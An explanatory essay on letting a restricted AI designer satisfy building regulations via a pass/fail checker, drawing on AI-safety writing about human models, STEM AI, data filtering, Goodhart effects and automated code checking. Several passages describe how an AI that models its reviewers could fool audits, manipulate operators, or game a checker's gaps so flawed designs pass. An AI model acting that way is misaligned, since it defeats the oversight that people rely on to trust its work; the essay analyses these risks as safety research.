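# Checking a restricted AI designer's work against regulations without teaching it the regulations

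## The proposal and the reasons for it

Some proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence safe would confine an AI system to technical design and keep knowledge of people and institutions out of it. But buildings, engines and chemical plants have to satisfy regulations, which come from institutions. One possible approach is for the AI system to submit its design to a separate checker, either a person or a program, that knows the rules and answers only "pass" or "fail". The AI system stops if the design passes; otherwise it revises the design and submits it again, or gives up.

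The AI system is a *restricted designer*, meaning that its builders have deliberately withheld knowledge of people and institutions from it. *The restriction* is the condition that the designer holds no usable knowledge of regulations, the bodies that enforce them or the people who apply them. Its training data may contain a stray mention of permits, but the designer must not be able to predict what a building inspector will accept. The checker's answer to one submission is a *verdict*.

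In a hypothetical case, a firm wants a layout for one floor of an office building, with desks, meeting rooms, corridors and two staircases. The layout must satisfy 44 rules that the AI designer has never seen, including one that sets a minimum corridor width. The designer understands geometry, structural loads, air flow and how fire spreads, and it has a brief that specifies, for example, the number of desks and the amount of daylight. It submits a layout in which one corridor is slightly too narrow, and the verdict is "fail". The designer can't tell from this verdict that the corridor is the problem. The fault could be in a door, a staircase, the distance from the farthest desk to an exit, or several of these at once, so the designer moves some walls and tries again.

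A human architect would look up the required corridor width in a minute, so withholding the regulations from the AI designer needs a good reason. The reason comes from an argument about how an AI system's knowledge of people affects how well anyone can check its work.

### The case against human models

A *human model* is any representation inside an AI system of how people think, judge or behave. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged safety researchers to put more effort into systems that work without them. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving of whatever looks good in the time available. Human models, in their sense, capture the procedures, and their example is a machine-learned model that accurately predicts whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome.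 A designer could build something worryingly similar from a checker's verdicts.

The main example is a mass transit system. Engineers have built a very capable AI system and want it to design the network for a new city, but they are not sure it is safe. They run it in a sandbox (a sealed test environment) on data from a fake city, and then from stranger fake cities to see how it handles unfamiliar inputs. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. The engineers must then decide whether to go ahead with the real city.

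Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how far the engineers can trust a design that looks good depends heavily on whether the system models humans. If it does not, a good-looking design is decent evidence of a good one, because the system knew about transit but little about the reviewers. A system that models humans can win approval either by designing good transit or by fitting the design to the reviewers' judgement. The engineers should expect to be fooled to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good design. The error favours designs that look good because the engineers have no measure of what they really want apart from human judgement.

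In that case, the engineers lack an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant express this through mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditors' judgement, which makes the audit less independent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the audit to an exam. The more a student studies past papers instead of the material, the more the score reflects skill at passing rather than knowledge of the material.

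Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out the human model does not remove the problem entirely. Auditors who reject a flawed design will debug the system that produced it, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws the auditors miss. The paper calls this *outer-loop optimisation* because people apply the pressure from outside the system, between versions. *In-loop optimisation* takes place inside the system, as it uses its model of the reviewers to search for outputs they would approve. Kumar and Garrabrant consider in-loop optimisation more dangerous because it is stronger and occurs more often.

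This distinction is awkward for the pass/fail arrangement. A restricted designer starts with no model of its checker to search against. But if it revises its design after every "fail", the checker becomes part of the design loop, and its verdicts gradually add the same pressure.

Kumar and Garrabrant extend the argument to things that nobody planned to audit, such as breaking into secure systems, concealing activity or manipulating the operators. All of these are easier with a good psychological model of humans, because such a model helps to predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. They never mention regulations, but the extension is short. Knowing which clauses an inspector reads loosely, or which submissions get only a quick look, is knowledge of exactly this kind. (Their other worries, among them that a system detailed enough to simulate people might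 create beings capable of suffering, have little bearing on a floor plan.)

They do not present the case as decisive. Human models may be the best way to get good performance on many tasks, and even tasks that seem independent of humans carry some information about the people who set them. Transit systems and office floors are designed for people, so even a bare statement of either problem contains some information about humans. They also suggest that developers should do human modelling very well if it is a good idea and not at all if it is a bad one, which gives little support to a restriction that only partly holds.

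### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) made the idea more specific. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure that it was not thinking about anything else. Such a system might solve very hard technical problems, and without complex models of human behaviour it would be much less able to trick its users.

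Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the proposal was probably not "outer aligned", meaning that even a model that did perfectly on its training objective would not be one that people would want. The best possible solver of STEM problems would probably acquire goals that are useful for almost any purpose and set it against humans. He hoped that training in practice would stop short of producing such a solver, and that the absence of human models would make this easier. The sandbox is also not enough by itself, because a model that considers only what is inside it could still create other models that consider what is outside.

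Another concern was that confining the system to STEM problems could severely limit its usefulness, although Hubinger noted that protein folding or nanotechnology alone might bring enormous economic gains. STEM AI also could not help with research on aligning later AI systems, because its safety depends on not thinking about humans. It could therefore produce powerful technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build, without matching progress on safety.

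Of these doubts, an outside checker addresses the one about usefulness, but not those about hostile goals or models that build other models. Predicting how a protein folds requires no permit, but the plant that makes a drug from the protein needs one, as does the office next to the plant. If a checker can supply the missing regulatory judgement, a STEM AI can take on regulated work that it otherwise couldn't.

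Hubinger mostly speculated about whether developers can keep a body of knowledge out of a capable model. Two later experiments make it look more practical. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter, a list of telltale terms, removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The resulting models did poorly on a test of the withheld knowledge but as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of the training data by individual tokens instead of whole documents.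 The method worked better as models grew. For the largest ones, filtering reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have.

Both experiments withheld a fairly compact subject. Nearly everything people write, including engineering textbooks, contains knowledge of people and institutions, so the same filters would have to remove far more text, and neither experiment shows what would be left. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use the dangerous information when given it in the prompt. Filtering limits what a model knows at the start, but it does not stop the model from using information it receives later, such as a checker's verdicts.

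### Why a building code is knowledge of institutions

Much of a building code is physics, which may seem a reason to let a technical designer have it. The *2021 International Building Code* (2021), a model text that American states and cities adopt as law, gives its purpose as a reasonable level of safety, health and general welfare, and the means it lists include structural strength, ventilation and fire protection. A designer could work out much of that from first principles.

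The rest is about government. The code's formal title has a blank for the jurisdiction's name. Its first chapter covers the authority and duties of the code official, the rights of owners and contractors, and due process of law. According to the chapter's introductory note, the code cannot be effective without provisions for administering and enforcing it. In the International Code Council's published text, Section 104.1 directs the building official to enforce the code and authorizes the official to interpret it. The wording alone therefore does not always settle whether a layout complies, and predicting the verdict can require predicting how the official will interpret the code.

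Even the corridor rule has people in it. The Massachusetts State Board of Building Regulations and Standards, in its *Code of Massachusetts Regulations*, sets the minimum at 44 inches, or 1,118 mm (the match with the 44 rules of the example is an accident). Then come the exceptions:

- 24 inches where the corridor only gives access to electrical, mechanical or plumbing equipment;
- 36 inches within a dwelling, or where the required capacity is under 50 occupants;
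- 72 inches in a school corridor with a required capacity of 100 or more.

Two corridors can have the same geometry and only one be legal, because the law puts their users in different categories.

The figure is based on assumptions about how people move. Spacing, a magazine about cities, traces it to a standard body width of 22 inches, doubled so that two lines of people can move side by side or in opposite directions. The magazine reports that the measurement dates from 1914 and was based on soldiers standing in line. A report by the National Bureau of Standards, now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the behavioural assumptions behind escape-route provisions, including those about how stress affects people's ability to get out quickly.

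The worry about audits is strongest for the parts of a code that concern enforcement and interpretation, and much weaker for a bare number. Knowing the width of a soldier's shoulders, for example, would not help anyone manipulate an inspector. An obvious alternative to the checker would therefore be to remove the material about institutions and give the designer the numbers.

### Where the checker comes from

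Kumar and Garrabrant allow for that alternative. They saw that a system without human models is hard to use, since somebody must first turn useful tasks into well-specified, human-independent ones. They assign this job to humans, or to systems that do not model humans. For the office floor, a person could read the 44 rules and write each one as a geometrical constraint.

Where such a translation works, it is simpler than any checker. But it works badly for rules that depend on how a design is used or on an official's interpretation, and Kumar and Garrabrant warn that explicit specifications usually leave out things that people care about. A full translation would also give the designer the content of the regulations, which the restriction was supposed to prevent, even if it didn't identify them as regulations. Leaving the rules with a checker is another way to make the task human-independent,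 at least for the designer, which gets only a technical problem and yes-or-no answers.

*Thoughts on Human Models* comes close to describing such a source. Most safety methods current in 2019 relied on people for feedback during training. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that some of the technical results might carry over to a setting without human models if a purely algorithmic, independent system replaced the human feedback. An automated code checker fits that description fairly well, but a human inspector fits it badly because every verdict is a small sample of one person's judgement, and a designer that collects enough of them has material for a human model.

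No paper seems to set out the regulatory version in full, though one may exist under another name. Its parts are familiar: the argument against human models, the STEM-only system, the use of an algorithm in place of human feedback, and the ordinary practice of submitting plans for approval.

### What a pass is worth

A design can satisfy the rules without serving their purpose. A *sound design* serves that purpose, whether or not the checker accepts it. For the office floor, this means roughly that people can work there safely and get out in a fire. A *false pass* is an unsound design that the checker accepts, and a *false fail* is a sound design that it rejects.

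Automated checkers already make both kinds of mistake. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), a blueprint for software that inspects AI systems for legal compliance, warns of false positives, in which the inspector labels a non-compliant system compliant because it never received the facts that show otherwise. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) reports the opposite mistake, in which a chatbot-based checker running on the model GPT-4o wrongly classified an AI system as prohibited under the European Union's AI law. On GPT-5, the same checker correctly classified the same system as high-risk, a class the law permits under conditions.

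Both of these works measure error against the law, but a false pass, as defined above, covers more. It may be a layout that breaks a rule undetected, or one that obeys all 44 rules but would still trap people in a fire because no rule covers its flaw. A *gap* is a kind of unsound design that the checker accepts, either because it misapplies the rules or because the rules don't achieve their purpose.

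Gaps in a check matter more once something is searching for designs that pass it. Goodhart's law, as usually stated, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, puts it in terms of probability. Someone who cares about property A notices that A is likely whenever B holds. They optimise for B and find that A is no more common than before. It therefore matters how the designer uses the verdicts it receives.

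MacDermott writes about tests for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, but his numbers also apply to floor plans. Suppose a designer produces 1,000 layouts, 10% of them sound, and the checker is right about 90% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones.

| | Checker passes | Checker fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound layouts | 90 | 10 (false fails) | 100 |
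| Unsound layouts | 90 (false passes) | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

In *final-check use*, the firm uses a verdict only to accept or discard a finished design. It discards each layout that fails and draws a new one until one passes. Even with a mediocre checker, a layout that passes is sound with probability 90/180, or 50%, which is five times the starting rate.

In *feedback use*, the designer uses verdicts to guide further design work, adjusting a failed layout until the checker accepts it. MacDermott also assumes here that the test is easy to get round, meaning that every bad candidate that fails has another bad candidate very close to it that passes. For example, a floor-plan checker might measure corridors only at the doorways. A small change at each doorway would then turn a "fail" into a "pass" and leave the rest of the corridor as narrow as before. If the designer adjusts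 all 1,000 layouts this way, all 1,000 pass but only 100 are sound, so the probability of soundness is back at 10%.

MacDermott derives the 50% mathematically from the set-up, but presents the 10% as his best guess about what training against such a test would do. That guess assumes evasion is easy. Feedback from a checker whose gaps are rare and far apart would do better than 10%.

Using a test only as a final check also has limits. If only 1% of designs are sound and a sound design is twice as likely to pass as an unsound one, a pass raises the probability that a design is sound to about 2%. One reader of MacDermott's post objected that the candidates are unlikely to be independent. This is a serious problem when all the layouts come from one designer, because a designer that misunderstands smoke may repeat the same mistake in the next layout. *When is it better to train on the alignment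 proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, disputes the clean division between tests for training and tests for validation, and argues that some imperfect measures are better held in reserve while others are more useful in training.

Final-check use is also wasteful. In the table, it discards 82% of the layouts, including ten sound ones, and the designer learns nothing from any of them. A firm that pays for each submission will want the designer to learn from rejections. Much engineering practice falls somewhere between these two approaches, as MacDermott says of validation in machine learning, where developers let earlier scores influence what they try next.

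Feedback from the checker could undermine the arrangement in two ways. Each verdict gives the designer a little information about the regulations, which may eventually defeat the restriction on what it knows. Feedback may also lead the designer to game the checker, so that layouts pass only because the checker can't detect their faults.

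## How human reviewers and software decide pass or fail

How serious either problem becomes depends partly on which rules the checker applies correctly and where it makes mistakes. Most research on software checkers concerns buildings, under the name *automated compliance checking*. *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions* (Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann, 2026) describes the four usual steps: turning the rule text into logic that a computer can run, preparing a digital model of the building, running the rules on the model, and reporting the results. A human plan reviewer does much the same with drawings and a copy of the building code, though rarely as separate steps.

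### From rule text to report

Turning rules into logic takes expert knowledge as well as programming. *A Knowledge Representation Approach in BIM Rule Requirement Analysis* (Solihin and Eastman, 2016) describes how developers built CORENET ePlanCheck, Singapore's national system for checking building plans. Analysts interviewed the owners of each rule and wrote down its exceptions, the objects it applied to and its unstated assumptions. This interpretation could take up to 30% of the time needed to implement a rule. The programmers who then wrote the software had not taken part in the interpretation, and some of the meaning was lost between the two groups.

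Even a simple corridor rule can go wrong at this stage. In *Parametric Modelling in Construction*, Warren uses an example from Approved Document M, the official guidance on access to buildings in England. It says a corridor should preferably be 1.8 m wide, but 1.2 m is enough if there are unobstructed passing spaces 1.8 m square. Warren wrote this rule in two ways for Solibri, a widely used commercial checking program. One version first tested whether the corridor was narrower than 1.8 m, and the other first tested whether it was at least 1.2 m wide. They were logically equivalent but gave different results, because Solibri reported only the last condition the corridor had passed. Careful testing would catch this, but most of the 92 people in the industry whom Warren surveyed had only a voluntary system for validating new rules, or none.

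The next step is to prepare a *building information model*, a three-dimensional model whose parts carry data. A door, for example, may have a width, a fire rating and a link to the wall that contains it. The checker can use only the model's contents and what it can work out from them. In one building that Fuchs and colleagues used, the thickness of the floor slabs was stored under the German label *Dicke*, and the checking code never found it. Elsewhere, one field gave the height of a stair riser as 0.55 m, roughly knee height, while another gave the maximum as 0.18 m.

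A building model may lack some things that the rules mention. For example, it can contain every room and door but no object called an escape path. Software must then build one by joining the spaces people would walk through, as Wu, Fuchs and colleagues explain in *The Beginning, Not the End*.

Once the data are in order, the software applies the rules mostly by measuring and comparing. Its report describes each problem in text, at best with a screenshot and the identifiers of the building elements involved.

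### Easy rules and hard ones

*Classification of rules for automated BIM rule checking development* (Solihin and Eastman, 2015) sorts building rules into four classes by what a computer needs in order to check them.

| Class | What the check needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data already in the model | Stair risers are between 100 and 180 mm high |
| 2 | Simple values derived from those data | A space of 50 m² or more has at least two doors |
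| 3 | Extra geometry built for the check | A wheelchair turning circle 1,525 mm across fits in the space |
| 4 | Proof that a proposed solution works | The escape route is adequate for the people in the building |

The 44 rules for the office floor would probably spread across all four classes. Comparing a corridor's width with 44 inches is class 1 if the model stores the width. The exception for corridors that serve fewer than 50 people is class 2 because it requires a headcount, which the software can derive from floor areas and uses. Measuring the distance from the farthest desk to an exit is class 3 because the software has to trace a path around walls and furniture.

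A rule that requires only an "adequate" escape route belongs in class 4. Several designs can satisfy it, and the designer must show that the proposed one works, for example with a simulation of a fire evacuation. Software can run the simulation, but a person must judge whether its assumptions suit the building and how much delay is tolerable.

These classes are only a rough guide to difficulty because they assume good data. Fuchs and colleagues note that a class 1 or 2 rule can be as hard to check as one from a harder class when the model lacks the relevant property and the software has to derive it from the geometry.

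### Human plan reviewers

Human reviewers bring the most knowledge. They know the code, local practice and years of earlier cases, and may notice dangers that no rule mentions. But they are inconsistent. Around 2012, Fiatech, an industry technology consortium, and the International Code Council ran a project called AutoCodes to test automated checking, and wanted manual reviews as a baseline. According to *Making the Case for Automated BIM Review*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR, they planned to submit the same 137 sheets of plans for a large Target store in 13 American jurisdictions. The reviewers were to check only access and egress (how people get in and out). ENR's *Minutes, Not Hours* reports that the committee started with those rules because they rest largely on objective clearances and geometry. Even so, manual review turned out to be "wildly erratic", and the group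 scaled the project back.

Some of that variation may be legitimate, since jurisdictions amend the model code in different ways. But ENR reports that Target also complained of erratic reviews within a single jurisdiction. Target is an interested party and its complaint gives no error rate, but other evidence also suggests that reviews are inconsistent. Solihin and Eastman cite a 2012 Fiatech study in which officers interpreted rules differently depending on their experience and locality. Warren cites research in which experienced professionals working from drawings were inconsistent and found only a small fraction of the errors.

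Human verdicts are also slow. Nawari and Lawal (2026), in *An Agentic AI System for Roof Design Compliance*, say that compliance review takes several weeks to several months where building departments are short of staff. At three weeks per verdict, a designer that needed 100 verdicts would wait almost six years. Human reviewers are therefore much better suited to checking the final design than to giving the designer feedback as it works.

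### Hand-coded rule engines

A rule engine such as Solibri or CORENET ePlanCheck contains only the rules that programmers have written into it. It produces the same result every time on the same model, and each check takes little more than computing time. Most of the work is in interpreting and programming the rules beforehand, and in updating them whenever the regulations change. Users usually can't see how the built-in checks work, so they have trouble judging whether a check matches the regulation.

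Because the engine is consistent, it repeats its mistakes. Warren repeats a warning from a 2009 paper by Eastman and colleagues that the biggest challenge is detecting rules that fail to identify a violation. An architect whose design is wrongly rejected has a reason to complain, and somebody investigates, but a missed violation produces the same output as a compliant building.

Chip design is a favourable case for a rule engine. Before a factory makes a chip, software runs a *design-rule check* on the layout, the flat shapes that the factory will print in each layer. The factory writes the rules for its own manufacturing process and supplies them in a separate file. They set, for example, the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between wires, and an advanced process can have thousands of them. The program that draws the layout doesn't need these rules built in, and the checking software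 can switch to another factory's process by loading a different file.

Checking a chip layout is easier than checking a building, because the software measures the shapes the factory intends to print, whereas a building model leaves out much of what the builders will make. The factory also writes its rules in geometrical terms, so nobody has to interpret a statute. However, designing and checking are separated only for convenience. Chip designers can normally read the rules, and the software shows them where each violation is. Passing the check does not establish that the circuit works, which engineers test separately, and some layouts that satisfy every rule still print badly.

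### Language models that read the code

A language model can check a design without anyone programming the rules first. In the usual arrangement, called *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches the building code for relevant passages and puts them into the model's prompt along with the facts about the design. The model can typically answer within seconds or minutes, even on provisions too vague for a rule engine, but it may apply the wrong passage.

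Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Building Code Review*, asked several models how much lighting power a US energy standard allows in a bank of 500 square metres. The correct answer was 3,019 watts. Some models instead answered 5,400, 5,500 or 7,585 watts, depending on which table of the standard they used. Some larger models tended to use values meant for rating a building's overall performance instead of the limits for an ordinary design. A checker using the highest figure would pass a bank with about two and a half times the permitted lighting power. This was a single question, so it cannot give an error rate.

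Nawari and Lawal ran a broader test on the Florida Building Code. They had four language models judge 15 roof designs in four categories, such as framing and sheathing (the boards under the roof covering). Each model made 60 decisions, choosing between compliant, requires review and non-compliant. A licensed architect and a structural engineer who had not helped develop the system supplied the reference answers. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 97%. It chose the right label all 60 times and lost marks only for its explanations and citations. Mistral Small 3.1 got 58 labels right, GPT-5 got 55, and GPT-4.1 nano got 47.

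The reference answers contained 15 "compliant" labels, 45 "requires review" and no "non-compliant". A program that always answered "requires review" would have scored 75%, and GPT-4.1 nano, which did almost exactly that, scored 78%. Because the test included no definite violations, the study could not measure how often a model passes one. Nawari and Lawal tested the drawing-reading software separately from the models that judge compliance, so the 97% does not include mistakes in reading the plans.

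The three weaker models produced 20 wrong labels. In 15 cases, they sent compliant work for review, which wastes time but lets nothing dangerous through. The other five errors all came from GPT-5, which cleared sheathing that needed review. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of error the same, so a firm choosing a checker would also want to know which kind each model makes.

### Hybrids

Hybrid checkers use a language model for part of the work and let ordinary software decide whether a design passes. Wan and colleagues connected a model to COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's program for checking commercial buildings against energy codes. The model turned a question about a bank building into a floor area, a building type and an edition of the standard, and COMcheck used these to do the calculation. The answer was consistently 3,019 watts.

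This arrangement can check only what is encoded in COMcheck, and the model can still give the software the wrong inputs. Wan and colleagues point out that the metric and American editions of the standard do not convert exactly. One threshold is 25,000 square feet in the American edition, or about 2,323 square metres, but 2,300 square metres in the metric edition. A building of 2,310 square metres is therefore above the threshold in the metric edition and below it in the American one.

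In another kind of hybrid, the language model writes a checking program that then runs without the model. Alnuzha and Bloch (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Adaptive Design Review*, built such a system into Revit, a program architects use to design buildings. Their first experiment covered six rules the system already held, and the system matched every request to the right rule. In the second, they asked for four new rules, five times each, and counted a trial as successful only if the code ran and judged the building correctly.

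Overall, 14 of 20 trials succeeded (70%), but the success rate varied greatly between rules. All ten trials succeeded for the two rules that compared simple quantities, which covered beam proportions and door width. The rule that bathroom doors must open outwards succeeded in three of five trials, and the rule that those doors must not hit furniture or plumbing succeeded in one of five.

In five of the six failures, the code ran normally but gave wrong answers. The system sends programming errors back to the language model for correction, but a wrong judgement produces no error message, so a person has to compare the results with the building. The three successes on outward-opening doors are weak evidence by themselves, because every bathroom door in the test building already opened outwards. Code that passed every door, whichever way it opened, would also have counted as a success. Alnuzha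 and Bloch later ran the successful rules on a different building model, and the results matched a manual check.

Fuchs and colleagues ran a harder test with 16 rules and 12 building models. A language model (GLM-4.7) wrote each checking function using four of the buildings and revised it after feedback from another four. The finished functions were then tested on the remaining four, which the model had not seen. The score was F1, which is 1 when a function flags exactly the right building elements and falls with missed violations and false alarms. The average was 0.55 on the buildings used for writing the functions and 0.40 on the unseen ones. On the unseen buildings, the scores were 0.38 for class 1 rules, 0.57 for class 2 and 0.21 for class 3.

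Class 1 did worse than class 2 mainly because of bad data. The function for slab thickness was perfect on the first two groups of buildings but missed all three violations in the last, where the data used the label *Dicke* (German for "thickness"). In that last group, the function for stair risers caught every violation, but only 30% of the elements it flagged were real violations. In class 3, the functions often used a rough box around an object instead of its true shape. The function for the wheelchair turning circle found only one of 22 violations on the buildings used for feedback. It had a perfect score on the unseen buildings, but those contained only two violations.

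Solibri supplied the reference answers for all of this. The scores therefore measure agreement with another program, which may itself misread a rule.

The results for speed are more encouraging. Writing and testing a function took between 4 and 57 minutes. After that, most functions took about 0.4 minutes to check all four unseen buildings, or six seconds per building. At that rate, a checker could apply 44 rules to a building in under five minutes, fast enough for a designer to submit hundreds of versions a day.

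### From a report to one bit

The pass/fail arrangement keeps only one bit of the checker's report. With 44 rules, there are 2<sup>44</sup> possible patterns of results, about 18 trillion, and all but one become "fail". A layout with a corridor one inch too narrow gets the same verdict as one with no usable staircase. Even full reports often leave out how the parts of a building depend on each other, which is one reason Wu and colleagues find automated repair of failed designs difficult.

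A single pass/fail bit also cannot record "requires review", so somebody has to decide in advance whether an uncertain case passes. If uncertainty counts as a fail, at most three of the 15 Florida roofs could have passed, because a roof needs four "compliant" labels and the experts gave only 15 such labels in total. If it counts as a pass, the checker accepts work that no one has cleared.

Requiring a layout to pass every rule also compounds the checker's errors. Suppose a checker judges each of the 44 rules correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. A layout that complies with every rule then passes with probability 0.97<sup>44</sup>, or about 26%. A layout that breaks exactly one rule passes only if the checker misses that violation and judges the other 43 rules correctly, which has a probability of about 0.8%. Such a checker therefore rejects most compliant layouts but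 rarely accepts one that breaks a rule.

Real mistakes are less evenly spread. A rule engine that cannot read the label *Dicke* may check everything else correctly, but it will miss every slab with that label, however often the designer submits the building. The chance of a wrong pass for that kind of fault is therefore close to 100%.

### Two sources of gaps

Some gaps arise because the checker misapplies the code, as it did with the missed slabs and would with the wrong lighting table. Someone who knows the code well can find these gaps by comparing the checker's verdicts with their own reading, and programmers can then correct the software.

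Other gaps arise because the code falls short of its purpose. Alnuzha and Bloch observe that regulations set minimum requirements and do not always reflect best practice. Suppose none of the 44 rules sets a minimum distance between the two staircases. A layout could then put them side by side, where one fire would block both, and a checker that applied every rule perfectly would pass it. Finding this gap would require evidence from outside the code, such as an evacuation simulation or the record of a real fire.

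The accuracy figures from 2025 and 2026 measure only how well a checker applies its rules. GPT-5.4's 60 correct labels match two experts' reading of the Florida code, and they would still count as correct if the code had a serious omission.

The two sources are harder to tell apart where officials have authority to interpret the code. If one official accepts a layout and another rejects it, there may be no settled reading that shows which of them misapplied the rule. The staircases are a clear case, because even a perfect checker would pass them until someone changed the code or the firm added its own requirement.

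## Searching for a passing design with yes-or-no answers

Suppose the checker applies all 44 rules correctly. The designer still has to find a layout that satisfies them. In the crudest method, the designer draws a layout, submits it and, if it fails, draws a new one from scratch, using nothing from the failed attempt.

### Blind resampling

If a fraction *p* of the designer's layouts would pass, blind resampling takes 1/*p* submissions on average. The designer makes at least one submission. With probability 1 − *p* it fails and the designer starts over, so the average number of submissions *N* satisfies *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*.

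Suppose the designer meets each of the 44 rules 90% of the time, and that meeting one rule doesn't change its chance of meeting another. A layout then meets all of them with probability 0.9<sup>44</sup>, or about 1%, so the designer needs about 103 submissions on average. If a human review takes ten working days, the search takes about four years. Roughly one search in twenty would take more than 300 submissions, or over eleven years.

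The result depends heavily on how often the designer gets a single rule right. The table assumes 260 working days a year. For software, it assumes 4.4 minutes per layout, the time needed to check 44 rules at the speed of the checking functions that Fuchs and colleagues tested.

| Chance of meeting each rule | Chance of meeting all 44 | Average submissions | Time with human review | Time with software |
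|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.5% | 9.6 | 19 weeks | 42 minutes |
| 90% | 0.97% | 103 | 4 years | 7.6 hours |
| 80% | 0.005% | about 18,400 | about 700 years | 56 days |

Blind resampling is therefore practical in a wide range of cases when the checker is a fast program, but in almost none when it is a human reviewer. The designer does not need to remember earlier verdicts, because the method uses the checker only to decide when to stop. The layout that finally passes may still be a false pass.

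Real rules are not independent, so multiplying their separate pass rates can overestimate or underestimate the joint pass rate. Wide corridors help with several rules at once, which raises the joint pass rate, but they also take space from rooms that have minimum sizes. *Good Enough is Better* (Maguire, Hardcastle and colleagues, 2025) multiplies separate chances in the same way to search for new alloys, and warns that the product can be too high or too low when the requirements share the same underlying physics.

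The search is much shorter if the checker names the failed rules and the designer can redraw each faulty part without changing the rest. A first layout breaks 4.4 rules on average. The designer redraws only those parts, and nine in ten of them then comply. The whole layout has a 64% chance (0.99<sup>44</sup>) of passing after two rounds and a 96% chance (0.999<sup>44</sup>) after three. Reaching a passing layout takes about 2.4 rounds on average, which is five weeks of human review instead of four years.

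That saving depends on how the failures are spread across the rules. Suppose instead that the designer always meets 43 of the rules but meets the last one only 1% of the time, perhaps because nothing in its brief suggests where the second staircase has to go. Blind resampling still takes about 100 submissions, much as before. Naming the failed rule saves none of them, because the designer still has to guess that one part about 100 times.

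### Bayesian optimisation with a pass/fail constraint

Chemists and materials scientists have a similar problem. A recipe for a new material may fail with no measurement to show how close it came, and each attempt takes time and money. Many use *Bayesian optimisation*, a family of methods that choose each new trial based on all the earlier results. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) reviews its use in automated laboratories, where the failures include films that peel and devices that short-circuit.

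*Anubis* (Hickman et al., 2025) names the features that make such problems hard. A constraint is *hidden* if the researcher does not know it in advance, and *non-quantifiable* if a trial reveals only whether it was satisfied. The office floor has 44 hidden constraints, which the checker merges into one non-quantifiable constraint.

For the office floor, the method would go like this:

1. The designer submits a few varied layouts and records each one with its verdict.
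2. It fits a classifier to these records. The classifier takes any layout, including one that nobody has submitted, and returns a probability that it would pass.
3. The designer generates many candidate layouts and scores each by its expected merit, such as the number of desks it adds, weighed against its probability of passing.
4. It submits the layout with the best score, adds the new verdict to the records, refits the classifier and returns to step 3.

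The usual classifier is a *Gaussian process*. It gives every possible layout a hidden score *f*, assuming that similar layouts have similar scores, and converts the score to a probability using 1/(1 + e<sup>−*f*</sup>). A score of 0 means a 50% chance of passing, a score of 2 means 88%, and a score of −2 means 12%. The checker's verdict on one layout largely determines the scores of layouts close to it. Scores stay uncertain for layouts unlike any the checker has judged, and many methods deliberately test some of these. Similarity depends on how the designer describes a layout to the classifier. Comparing layouts by corridor widths and room areas would give different similarities from comparing them by wall positions.

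The simplest way to weigh the candidates in step 3 is to multiply each one's improvement over the best layout to have passed so far by its chance of passing. Suppose that best layout holds 60 desks. One candidate would hold 70 but has a 20% chance of passing, so its score is 10 × 0.2 = 2. Another would hold 64 and has an 80% chance, so its score is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, and the designer submits that one. Before anything has passed, there is no best layout to improve on, so a common approach is to ignore merit and submit whichever candidate seems most likely to pass.

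A low pass rate causes trouble at this early stage. If 1% of layouts pass, an opening batch of ten contains no pass about nine times in ten. Without a passing example, the classifier can only steer the designer away from layouts like those already rejected. Because a single yes-or-no answer covers all 44 rules, finding the first pass may use up much of the budget.

### How much the method saves

*Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Max-Value Entropy Search* (Perrone, Shcherbatyi and colleagues, 2019) describes an early test of the method with pass/fail feedback. The researchers compared six methods on ten problems in which a program tunes a machine-learning model's settings, subject to a limit such as a maximum file size. Each method began with five random trials and continued to about 100, and every run was repeated 20 times. The researchers then ranked the methods by the best permitted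 result each had found. Their own method had the best average rank, 3.08, against 4.21 for random search.

These problems were far easier than the office floor, since a random trial satisfied the limit 51.5% of the time. The ranks measure the quality of the best permitted result, not the number of trials needed to get a first pass. The winning method broke the limit in 47% of its trials, hardly less often than random search at 50%, and did better because it chose more useful trials.

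A designer can count the desks in a rejected layout, whereas a chemist whose synthesis fails has no product to measure. Perrone and colleagues tested whether using measurements from rejected trials helps, and found that it worsened their own method's average rank, to 3.63. In all ten problems the best result overall broke the limit, so using the forbidden trials' results steered the search towards them. Floor plans carry the same risk, because a floor with no corridors has room for the most desks.

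Hickman and colleagues simulated a search with a pass rate closer to 1%. It covered 1,276 candidate materials for solar cells. Only 111 met the hidden pass/fail constraint, chemical stability, and only seven of those also had suitable electrical properties. Over 100 runs, random search tried about 174 materials (13.6%) on average before it found one of the seven. The best method with a classifier needed about 50 (3.9%).

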